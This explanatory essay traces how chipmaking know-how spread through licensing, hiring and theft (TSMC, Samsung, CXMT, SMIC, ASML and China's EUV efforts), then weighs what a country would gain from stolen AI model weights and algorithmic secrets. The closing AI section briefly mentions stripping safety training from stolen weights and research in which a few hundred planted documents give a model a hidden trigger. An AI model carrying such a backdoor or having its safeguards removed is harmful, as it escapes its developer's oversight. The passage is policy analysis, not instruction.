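The authors have also changed their minds about how well experience carries over within a firm. In Taipei Times (2024), Goldberg wrote that learning was more specific to the firm than to each generation of chips, and that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC could therefore repeat its success abroad. In the 2026 version, making a wafer of a different technology adds less than a fifth as much to a firm's learning as making one of the same technology. The prediction about TSMC has nonetheless held up well. TSMC's first plant in Arizona opened late, partly for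 lack of skilled workers, but by the end of 2024 its yields were about as good as those of comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC had trained American recruits in Taiwan for a year or more and sent many of its own staff to Arizona.

In the historical part of the study, the economists found no national chip industry outside the United States that developed without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all subsidised their chipmakers, but the economists think the first three got further partly because they were American allies whose firms could buy, license or be taught the technology. The finding is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that foreign technology is necessary. Every country that tried to build a chip industry, including the ones that failed, had some access to foreign technology, so there is no example of a capable country that had to manage without any.

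Four of the five authors released a follow-up paper in October 2026. According to Market Business News, it argues that machine makers and chipmakers each know things the other does not. Machine makers understand the machine's controls, and chipmakers see what goes wrong on the production line. Machine makers take some of what they learn to their next customer, and engineers who travel between plants spread more of it. In El Financiero's *Qué revela la crisis de Nvidia sobre la guerra de los chips*, Goldberg reports that cutting China off from foreign manufacturing knowledge greatly reduced its chip output in a simplified experiment with the model. This result depends on the estimated weight on foreign wafers, which is uncertain. Goldberg also warns that such restrictions may push Chinese firms to find other solutions.

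### How Taiwan and South Korea learned

Taiwan's government bought its start in chipmaking from RCA, an American electronics company. In 1976 RCA agreed to license a manufacturing process to a state research institute and to train its engineers. About forty of them spent months in RCA's plants in the United States, each learning a particular part of the work. The process was somewhat behind the best of the time, which probably made RCA more willing to sell it and certainly made it easier to teach. The institute opened a pilot plant in 1977. It reported that within six months about 70 percent of the plant's chips worked, a better yield than RCA was getting in its own plants.

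The licence came with full documentation, so we cannot tell from this case how much the Taiwanese learned from the documents and how much from the training. But they could hardly have beaten their teachers' yield by following the manual alone. Several of the trainees went on to run the industry. The institute spun off United Microelectronics in 1980 and TSMC in 1987. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, and the Dutch company Philips contributed money and technology in return for a stake. Taiwan had also prepared by setting up a laboratory to study microelectronics when its factories were still only assembling foreign chips.

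South Korea began at a similar level. When its government named semiconductors a strategic industry in the late 1970s, income per head was $459 a year, about the same as Guatemala's. Large family-owned conglomerates led the effort, and a government research institute worked alongside them. In 1983 Samsung licensed the design of a 64-kilobit memory chip from Micron, then a small American company, and manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan. It had a working chip by the end of that year.

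Samsung also opened an office in Silicon Valley and staffed it with Korean-born engineers who had worked for American chip companies. These engineers designed later chips and trained engineers sent from Korea, and Samsung had its teams in the two countries compete to develop the same product. Japanese memory engineers are said to have flown to Seoul at weekends to advise for cash, without telling their employers. Micron's design saved Samsung time on its first product but was soon obsolete. By then Samsung's engineers could design the next chip themselves, and within a decade the company had caught up with the Japanese leaders.

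The three Korean conglomerates in the chip business made 22 technology agreements in 1983–85, mostly with American firms. Japanese firms offered much less because they correctly expected the Koreans to become competitors.

China wanted the same arrangement but mostly could not get it. It could not trade market access for know-how, as it had with cars, because until the 2010s it exported most of the electronics it assembled and its home market for chips was too small. Goldberg and colleagues take this explanation from the political scientist John Minnich, who documents several failed attempts to find foreign partners for China's chosen chip companies. The remaining option was to hire people away from foreign firms.

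### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song is the most famous of these hires. He studied at Berkeley under one of the inventors of the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin that leaks less current than a flat one. He then worked on process development at TSMC for about 17 years. He left in 2009 after losing out on a promotion, taught at a Korean university with ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011. Some of his former colleagues also moved to Samsung.

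TSMC sued and gave the court an analysis that found Samsung's chips had come to resemble TSMC's more closely in each generation from 45 to 28 nanometres. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets. The ruling came too late to matter much, because Samsung was already making 14-nanometre FinFET chips, some months before TSMC had its equivalent in production, and had won part of Apple's business.

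In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry, which was struggling with its 28-nanometre process. SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips by the end of 2019. In a 2020 resignation letter, which he later withdrew, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, and that most companies would need ten or more. He had an interest in making this claim, but SMIC's 7-nanometre chips did turn up in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 and in a Huawei phone in 2023.

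In the 2000s, SMIC hired more than a hundred people from TSMC and obtained many of its documents. TSMC sued twice, and a California jury found that SMIC had misused dozens of trade secrets. SMIC paid $375 million in two settlements and gave TSMC some of its shares. It was still well behind TSMC when Liang arrived. The documents had helped SMIC set up older processes but covered nothing that TSMC had not yet developed, whereas Liang could work out what to try next.

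Liang does not deserve all the credit for this, because Samsung had been developing FinFETs in an alliance with IBM, and SMIC had a great deal of state money and good foreign machines. No public evidence shows that he took documents to either company. His career fits the view that an experienced engineer is worth more than documents. But he was a research director with a choice of employers and thousands of people under him, and few of the engineers Chinese firms have hired could have done what he did.

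### Twelve pages of notes

The case of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the main working memory of computers, shows more clearly how technology transfer uses both documents and people. In 2016 CXMT began hiring engineers from Samsung, offering at least twice their previous pay after tax. One of them, a manager surnamed Jeon, had worked at Samsung for 28 years, toward the end estimating the cost of equipment for new plants.

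Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT highlights tragedy* reports Jeon's testimony about what happened next. The new team's first process recipe plan for 18-nanometre DRAM, a document that lists the machines, the order of the steps and the conditions for each, was far from complete, although the team included several people who had worked on Samsung's chips. Then an engineer surnamed Park joined. He had worked on the overall sequence of Samsung's 18-nanometre process, and investigators found that he had copied its details by hand before he left. The team then completed CXMT's 615-step plan quickly, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards. In 2018 the company committed 1.5 trillion won to buying all the equipment for the plant at once. Jeon said nobody would take such a risk without being certain the plan worked.

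Park's notes came to 12 pages, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. At about fifty steps to a page, they must have been very terse, and would have been close to useless to anyone who did not already know what each step was for. But the experienced engineers had not managed without them either. They mostly lacked knowledge that can be written down, such as the order of the steps and the temperature for each, which nobody remembers for all 615 steps.

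Most of the other defendants, however, say they did not know the plan was stolen and that former Samsung engineers had pooled their memories and experience to develop it. They have a reason to say this, since it is harder to prosecute people for using what they remember than for taking written notes. Jeon had a reason to contradict them. He had denied the charges at his first trial and confessed on appeal, and in October 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced his sentence from seven years to five, partly because he had testified in a related case. But the investigators also have physical evidence, including photographs of Samsung's plan on a server. Jeon also said that CXMT's chief executive at the time had threatened to report the Korean staff to their own government unless they brought him Samsung's recipes. If that is true, the company did not think hiring the staff was enough without the recipes.

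Even with both, CXMT needed years. It was selling memory chips by 2019, but Korean prosecutors say it didn't reach mass production at the level of the stolen process until 2023, seven years after Park copied his notes. By then, many of the Korean engineers were out of a job. Industry officials say Chinese chipmakers typically push out such recruits after three or four years, once the factory is running and local staff have learned the work. The Soviet advisers at the Chinese steel plants had stayed about as long.

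A larger set of documents may be much less useful. According to *Ex-SK hynix employee gets prison term upheld* (여, 2026), a man surnamed Kim who worked for the Chinese sales arm of SK hynix, another Korean memory maker, photographed 170 confidential documents, about 5,900 pages. He copied parts of them into a résumé that he sent to Chinese firms, including Huawei's chip design company. Kim seems to have used the documents mainly to advertise himself. The authorities recovered most of them, so nobody knows how useful they would have been to a rival.

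The 2025 leak at TSMC is unusual because the recipient was a supplier. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip machinery, along with two people who had been working at TSMC. They alleged that he had asked his former colleagues for confidential data on the 2-nanometre process, which was about to go into production, and had photographed it. They said he wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy them for its new lines. Tokyo Electron dismissed him and said it had found no sign that the information had reached anyone else.

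Photographs may well have been enough here, because Tokyo Electron's engineers already knew their own machines and only had to learn what TSMC's process required of them. The former employee contributed his contacts and an idea of what to ask for. Goldberg and her co-authors describe the same flow of knowledge between chipmaker and supplier, but in this case TSMC had not agreed to it. The same photographs would have helped a rival foundry much less, because it would also have had to develop the several hundred other steps in the process.

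### SMIC and CXMT in late 2026

SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with its most advanced process, N+3. A microscopic analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*, found that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, which went into volume production in 2020. Its finest metal wires are 32.5 nanometres apart from centre to centre, compared with 36 nanometres in a current Intel processor made with the far newer 18A process. But Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, notes that N+3 falls short of modern processes in performance and efficiency, and Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, still classes it as a 7-nanometre process. TSMC has been producing 2-nanometre chips since late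 2025.

SMIC did this without EUV lithography machines, which it cannot buy. It prints the finest layers with older machines by exposing each one several times through different masks, probably at least four. This takes at least four times as long for those layers and adds steps that can go wrong. The effect on yield depends on how reliable the factory already is. If each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, adding 100 steps to a process of about 1,000 lowers the yield from 90.5 to 89.6 percent. At 99.9 percent, it lowers the yield from 37 to 33 percent, a loss of about a tenth of the output.

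SMIC does not publish its yields. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40 percent of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, which SMIC makes, were usable, about twice the share of a year earlier. Yield is also a poor guide to skill unless the chips being compared are similar. In the survey that Goldberg and her co-authors used, every Chinese order in 2005–08 had a yield above 75 percent, while 89 percent of Taiwanese orders did, because China was making older and easier chips.

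In 2025 SMIC had about 5 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking, and TSMC had roughly 70 percent. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent of it coming from customers in China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

CXMT is closer to its rivals. By early 2025 it was selling memory chips from a 16-nanometre process, a generation that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had reached around 2020. In the second quarter of 2025 it had about 4 percent of the world DRAM market by sales, which put it fourth, far behind those three. It publishes no yields either. It is now trying to enter the market for high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside AI processors. The same three companies dominate that market. A stack works only if every chip in it does, so a low yield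 that a maker of ordinary memory could tolerate becomes much more costly.

Since 2022, American export controls have made it harder for both companies to get foreign machines and the engineers who service them, but have also led Chinese customers to order from the two companies. If the estimates by Goldberg and her co-authors are right, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer made in its own country as from one made abroad, so the extra orders should make up for some of the foreign help that SMIC has lost.

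## Has China been able to copy the machines that print advanced chips?

SMIC exposes its finest layers several times over because it cannot buy the machine that would print them in one go. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes that machine. It prints with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in Chinese factories use 193. The narrowest line a machine can print has a width of

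w = k₁ λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process and in practice lies around 0.3. The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35 and get down to 38 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an NA of only 0.33 and still reach 13.

ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Tupolev had three complete B-29s to copy, but Chinese engineers have apparently had to work from loose parts and from what former ASML employees know.

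### From tin droplet to wafer

No lamp produces useful amounts of EUV light. Air, glass and almost everything else absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

ASML makes EUV light from molten tin. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a generator shoots tin droplets about 25 microns across through a vacuum at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma reaches about 220,000°C and gives off the light. This happens 50,000 times a second, or 60,000 in the newest machines. At 50,000 a second, the droplets are only 1.4 millimetres apart, so each one explodes right next to the one behind it.

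The laser comes from TRUMPF, a German machine-tool maker. TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* describes how the laser amplifies a pulse of a few watts more than 10,000 times in five stages. The latest version has over 450,000 parts, according to the trade magazine Fabricating & Metalworking.

A curved mirror called the collector catches the light. It faces the plasma, and flying tin would soon ruin it if a stream of gas didn't turn the tin into vapour and carry it away. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that a collector now typically lasts well over a year. But the gas also absorbs some of the light, so engineers need a flow that protects the mirror without dimming the beam too much.

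More mirrors carry the light to the mask, which is itself a mirror with the circuit pattern on it, and from there to the wafer. They come from the German optics company Zeiss, whose former eastern branch in Jena had been one of the Stasi's best customers. Each has up to 100 layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects up to 70 percent of the light, according to ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age*. The losses multiply, as they do with the steps of a chip process. After ten reflections the share of the light that remains is

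0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or about 3 percent. If a rival's mirrors reflected 65 percent, it would have 1.3 percent left. Each mirror would look nearly as good as one from Zeiss, but less than half as much light would reach the wafer.

The mirrors must also be so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre, according to Zeiss. The optics warm up by thousandths of a degree while the machine runs, which is enough to spoil chips. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes how thousands of actuators keep adjusting the optics to compensate.

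Finally, the wafer has to be in the right place. It sits on a table that floats on magnets and accelerates at 5 g, while the mask accelerates at 15 g in the opposite direction. Sensors check the wafer's position about 20,000 times a second, to within the width of an atom, according to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*.

No single company knows how to do all this. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, suppliers provide about 80 percent of the company's materials and parts. Zeiss, for example, polishes the mirrors, so a rival that hired every engineer at ASML's headquarters would still not know how to do that. To speed up work on the light source, ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company developing it. ASML's own contribution is largely knowing how to make the parts work together, which is organisational knowledge.

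### Why it took ASML so long

Reuters dates ASML's first working EUV prototype to 2001, but *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), the company's own history, says a small group started building one that year and shipped the first two in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York. The New York machine printed the first full-sized test chips in 2008. The first product with a chip made with EUV, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started the programme in 1997, had once predicted volume production by 2006. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*.

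ASML expected the optics to be hardest, but Zeiss solved the optical problems fairly early and the light source took much longer. In 2010 the source produced one watt. Engineers found that flattening the droplet first gave more light, and learned to stop the plasma from feeding back into the laser. Power rose to 10 watts, then 50, then 100, and in 2018 reached 250, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour. The sources in commercial machines now produce about 600 watts, and ASML has run a 1,000-watt source under the conditions customers would require, as Reuters reported in February 2026.

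A follower can skip some of this. Anyone can read on ASML's website that flattening the droplet helps, but not how to do it 50,000 times a second without missing. Followers also know that EUV lithography works, which was not obvious at first. When the Japanese physicist Hiroo Kinoshita presented his first EUV images in 1986, his audience was highly sceptical.

Still, Nikon and Canon knew all this too. They dominated lithography before ASML did, but neither has ever sold an EUV machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that this is "not a technology you can brute-force your way into". Their example is less discouraging for China than it sounds, because Nikon and Canon had shareholders and could stop when the costs looked too high.

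### Two million lines of code

Software is the easiest part of ASML's knowledge to steal. In early 2014 a former ASML engineer, Zongchang Yu, founded two companies a month apart, Xtal in Silicon Valley and Dongfang Jingyuan Electron in Beijing. Xtal hired engineers from the ASML division that wrote optical proximity correction software, which alters the pattern on a mask so that the shapes print correctly. According to a press investigation reproduced by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one of these engineers had copied all 2 million lines of the source code and put part of it on a server where about thirty people at the two companies could read it.

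Within two years Xtal had a competing product and a $27 million contract from Samsung. ASML said it had spent ten years and $100 million on the same technology. ASML's lawyer told the jury that Xtal had avoided the dead ends "because it knew which ones were dead ends". Fuchs's papers probably saved the Soviet bomb designers time in a similar way. Xtal's lawyer admitted the theft but said the company had never used the code.

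The jury found for ASML in November 2018 and awarded it $223 million, according to Clarke's *ASML wins punitive damages in Chinese IP theft case*. The final judgment, in May 2019, was for $845 million. ASML (2019) said this was based mainly on the research and development costs Xtal had saved, so ASML had good reason to emphasize the contrast between two years and ten. ASML did not expect to collect the money, because Xtal was bankrupt, but it stood to receive most of Xtal's intellectual property.

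Yu had left for China before the police came to arrest him. In 2019 Dongfang received a Chinese patent covering this kind of software, and it later received a government award for promising companies. ASML's lawyers had described the theft in court as a plot on behalf of the Chinese government. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, rejected that and blamed a handful of employees who wanted to get rich.

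Xtal had both the code and people who had worked on it, so the case cannot show what either would have achieved alone. It is also weak evidence about how hard the rest of the machine is to copy, because source code is among the most explicit forms of knowledge and this software brought in less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, 2025) revealed a much more ambitious attempt. In early 2025, a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine that fills nearly an entire factory floor. When Reuters published this in December, the machine was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

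The story relies mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. Neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved, responded to Reuters. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China is developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

The team's core consisted of former ASML engineers, many of them born in China and recently retired. China's recruitment drive offered such experts signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). They worked in the laboratory under false names. One was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus, and he later recognised old colleagues in the laboratory who were also using aliases. Another recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology, and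 his group at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

Reuters' sources said that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Outsiders cannot check this, but it fits what happened at CXMT and, much earlier, in Rhode Island. It also fits the prototype's weaknesses. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss, and ASML's engineers could hardly have brought Zeiss's knowledge of how to make them.

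The parts came from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through the second-hand market. Sometimes a chain of companies hid the real buyer. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment. The prototype also contains Nikon and Canon components that are subject to export restrictions. Salvaged parts gave the team components it could not yet make and examples to study, but they are a poor basis for production because every machine would need its own set.

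About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components of both EUV and DUV machines, with a camera over each desk. Anyone who reassembled a component successfully got a bonus. Filming the work is a simple way around the problem Cowan, David and Foray describe, that skilled people seldom have time to write down what they do. The recordings show which piece comes off first and how tightly it fits, but not why ASML chose that fit or how its supplier made the piece. The graduates also get hands-on practice, which may prove more valuable than the recordings.

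Research institutes supplied most of what the project couldn't get by hiring people or salvaging parts. One institute in Changchun worked out how to bring the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, though the optics still need a lot of refinement. The team building the prototype had first tried to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus. When that failed, they made the prototype many times larger to get more power.

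Secrecy may be slowing the work. Huawei keeps its teams apart, and one person told Reuters that the teams don't know what the others are working on. Some of ASML's worst problems came from the way components affected each other, as when the plasma disturbed the laser, and isolated teams would find such faults harder to trace. Macrakis thought secrecy had hurt East Germany's chip programme in a similar way.

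### The older generation

China has got further with DUV. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass production of immersion DUV machines. These are the most advanced DUV machines, and they project light through a layer of water to print finer lines. "Mass production" meant about five machines in 2026 and roughly twenty in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and others. Aishengna had absorbed teams from two earlier Chinese lithography companies. The same anonymous source said its machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts noted that producing a handful of machines does not show that they can stay accurate over thousands of wafers.

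The Chinese machines may also depend on foreign parts. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, the Financial Times reported in September that China's leading DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses of a type sold only to ASML. If so, optics are the main obstacle in both generations of machine. China could take lenses out of old machines to build a few new ones, but probably not hundreds.

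An older Chinese company, SMEE, has more production experience with dry DUV machines, which use no water and print coarser patterns. By the company's own figures, reported in the state-run Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, its machines have helped make more than 10 million wafers and are running over 92 percent of the time. These figures are plausible for a technology this mature. If they are right, SMEE is now learning from machines in daily use, as ASML does.

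### Fifteen watts

At a fair in the autumn of 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with an output of more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Alumni of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University had founded the company two years earlier. The company says that the source can run for over 100 hours, that 90 percent of the components are Chinese, and that a commercial version will take another three to five years.

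Commercial machines have about forty times as much power as Langdao's 15-watt prototype, and the real gap is probably larger. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao measured its power at the plasma, whereas ASML measures what is left after the collector. Langdao's other figures support this. Its 1,000-watt laser turns a little over 2 percent of its power into EUV light, which makes just over 20 watts before any losses, and a collector would probably lose more than a quarter of that. To reach hundreds of watts, the company would need a laser closer to TRUMPF's, which delivers tens of kilowatts, and a collector that survives the extra tin.

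Cymer's sources produced 11 watts during wafer exposure in 2012, and ASML and Cymer then took about six years to reach 125 to 150 watts. If Langdao's measurement is comparable to Cymer's, which is doubtful, Langdao is about fourteen years behind.

A second start-up, EUVIC Optics, has a prototype that differs from ASML's design. The company plans to use solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide ones, mirrors made of many small segments, and wider nozzles that should clog less, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). It had just raised about $7 million, roughly a thousandth of what ASML spent. Its chief executive says the prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and developing resists. Both are useful because a Chinese EUV machine would need Chinese resists and masks.

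*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two Korean professors who see other motives for publicising such prototypes. Ahn thinks China may want to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-backed projects have to show results and that publicity attracts money.

### When might a Chinese machine make chips?

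Ahn believes China could demonstrate an EUV machine once but is unlikely to have one fit for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. He expects the optics to be among the biggest hurdles, and says in ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* that "Even ASML could not build an EUV machine without Zeiss". A factory would also need masks, resists and protective films that suit the machine, and experience controlling particles and hydrogen. ASML and its customers gained that experience on hundreds of machines in daily use, while China has none in production.

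Others are less confident that China is so far behind. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. If Reuters' sources are right, the Shenzhen prototype was already running by then. ASML is the world's leading expert on these machines and apparently did not know this, which is a good reason to doubt outside estimates of Chinese progress, including the pessimistic ones. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a Chinese light source was "technically feasible" and "just a question of timeline".

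The two camps are mostly talking about different milestones, so they disagree less than they seem to. The 2028 and 2030 targets are for working chips from the prototype, while Ahn means machines that a factory can rely on. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006 and printed test chips two years later, but the first commercial product came eleven years after that. At the same pace, a machine finished in early 2025 would print test chips in 2027 and lead to products in 2038. By that measure, neither the Chinese targets nor Ahn's view is unreasonable. China might move faster than ASML because it has the veterans' experience and knows which design works, or slower because it has no equivalent of Zeiss and has to develop everything at once.

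In October 2026 Fouquet still put the likelihood of "a major competition in China" at "pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*, and said that people had been predicting a Chinese rival for 25 years. He was speaking to investors, who wanted to hear that. He may well be right about competition and still underestimate what China could do with a bad machine. At the ratio of output to source power that ASML reached in 2018, a machine with a 50-watt source would expose about 25 wafers an hour. No company that could order from ASML would want a machine that slow, but SMIC, which cannot, might accept one if it printed the pattern correctly in one exposure instead of four.

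## What would a country gain from stolen AI secrets?

A rival may need only a file to get a leading AI model, whereas to get ASML's machines it has to learn to make the mirrors, the laser and much else. The core of a model is its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that the developer's computers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

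*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) divides the technical secrets of AI companies into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them. Helen Toner heads the Georgetown research centre CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Nobody has measured how fast such secrets become outdated, so the last column below is a rough estimate.

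| Secret | Form | What a thief still needs | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A file of several terabytes | Chips and software to run it | Months, until newer models overtake it |
| Algorithmic secrets | Anything from one sentence to a researcher's judgement | Chips, data and a team that can train models | Months for a single method, years for judgement |
| Training data | Text, ratings and worked examples | Chips and a training method | Longest for material by human experts |
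| Hardware | Chip designs, and software that links chips | A factory that can make the chips | A generation or two of chips |

### A file that works by itself

A model's weights are as explicit in form as knowledge can be, because a computer can copy a list of numbers without error. But no engineer wrote those numbers, and the people who trained the model can explain only part of how they produce an answer. Like the working lasers in Collins's study, weights contain information that no person has. Unlike someone copying a laser, however, someone copying weights does not have to rebuild them.

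Stolen model weights differ from what earlier spies and copiers obtained. The Soviet engineers who copied the American bomb and bomber, and the East German chipmakers, had a design or a specimen but still had to work out how to manufacture it. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, argues that stolen blueprints help China less than the knowledge needed to turn them into working systems. A thief with a model's weights has nothing to manufacture, because the developer has already applied that knowledge.

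The leak of Meta's LLaMA models in 2023 gives some idea of what outsiders can do with a model's weights. In February Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Within another week or so Georgi Gerganov, a programmer who had not helped train the models, released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In March a Stanford group, which had its own access to the weights, spent less than $600 turning the same version into a passable chatbot. Their work was easier than a spy's would be, because Meta had published a paper describing the models and the code to run them. A thief might have to work these details out from the file. But engineers who have built similar models would recognise most of the design, and China has many such engineers.

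A thief also escapes the developer's rules, because a company can watch for misuse and block it only when it runs the model itself. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who run a published model on their own hardware can strip out its safety training, and a thief could do the same to a stolen one. For some purposes, a stolen model would therefore be more useful than paid access to the developer's version.

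Those purposes probably matter most to a government. In April 2026 Lohn gave the example of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, so China could not subscribe to find out what it could do. An intelligence agency looking for flaws in foreign software would need only a few copies of such a model, and could keep them secret.

The gain in ordinary work would be smaller, because the thief would gain only the stolen model's advantage over the best model it can already get. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is free to download. Moonshot says the model trails the leading American models overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind. If that is right, a stolen model would give China an advantage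 for about six months, until its own models were as good. China would then have to steal a newer model to stay level with the leader.

### What the file leaves out

A country that stole a model's weights could not tell from them how the model was made, including which texts it was trained on, the order of the training stages, and which experiments failed. Toner points out that the country could still modify the model and build on it. It could train the model further for a new task, use the model's answers to train its own (distillation), or use the model for AI research. These are real advantages, but none of them amounts to knowing how to train a better model from scratch.

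Copying the B-29 taught Soviet suppliers new skills, but engineers who run a stolen model mostly learn how to run it. The model might give a country's developers time to build their own, as Russian engines did for China's engine makers, or it might displace some of their research, as the secrets the Stasi stole did in East Germany.

The file also lacks the software around the model. A programmer who uses an AI agent relies on a program that gives the model the right files, lets it run commands, and asks permission before it does anything risky. The source code of one such program, Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked on 31 March 2026 after the company mistakenly included it in a public release. The code was about half a million lines long and contained no weights. Competitors could read how Anthropic instructs the model and keeps it on course during long tasks. They probably gained less than the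 size of the leak suggests, because OpenAI and Google had already published the source of their own command-line coding agents. Lohn mentions that readers in China would also have found a routine for poisoning models built to copy the product.

A thief must also decide whether to trust what it has stolen. Khariton's team could test the papers from Fuchs by repeating the calculations, but nobody can check a model's weights so thoroughly. Lohn cites research in which as few as 250 planted documents gave a model a hidden trigger, and says that the Chinese authorities are acutely aware that a developer might build one in. A government might use a stolen American model to look for software flaws, where it can test each result, but hesitate to let it run a power grid.

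Finally, a thief needs computing power to run the model, and the amount depends on the number of users. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, which makes a two-terabyte file. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 15 chips, or in practice two servers with eight each. Most governments could obtain that many. But if one copy can answer 200 people at once, a service with a million simultaneous users needs 5,000 copies and 80,000 chips. The figure of 200 is an assumption, and engineers can reduce the memory a model needs. Even so, a country short of chips would get much more out of stolen weights in its intelligence services than in its economy. A company that offered the model to the public would also risk exposure, because customers could compare its answers with the original's.

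### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and findings about how to design and train models. Toner says they can often be stated in a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers who change jobs frequently carry them in their heads between companies and countries.

A finding that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, chose to publish in March 2022 shows how much one sentence can be worth. The number of calculations needed to train a language model is roughly

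C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A developer with a fixed C can have a large model that has read little or a smaller one that has read more. DeepMind found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives

N ≈ √(C / 120)

Two months earlier, Meta had finished training OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. That took about 3.15 × 10²³ calculations. By DeepMind's rule, Meta should have used them to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. That model would have been better than OPT-175B and, at less than a third of the size, much cheaper to run.

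If DeepMind had kept the finding secret, leaking the phrase "twenty tokens per parameter" would have been enough to reveal it. The leak would have helped Meta a great deal but been useless to a country without chips or people who could train models. The rule also became outdated quickly. Within a year, developers were training small models on far more text than it recommends, because they had realised that the cost of running a popular model matters more than the cost of training it.

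In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took secrets of this kind from employees' discussions of the company's technology, according to a July 2024 New York Times report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. There is no public evidence that anyone used the information, though such evidence would be hard to find. TSMC could compare Samsung's chips with its own, but a company that changes the proportions of a training run leaves very little for outsiders to examine.

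### How much is a better method worth?

Better methods let a developer get the same result from less compute, so researchers often multiply the two together and speak of effective compute:

E = A × C

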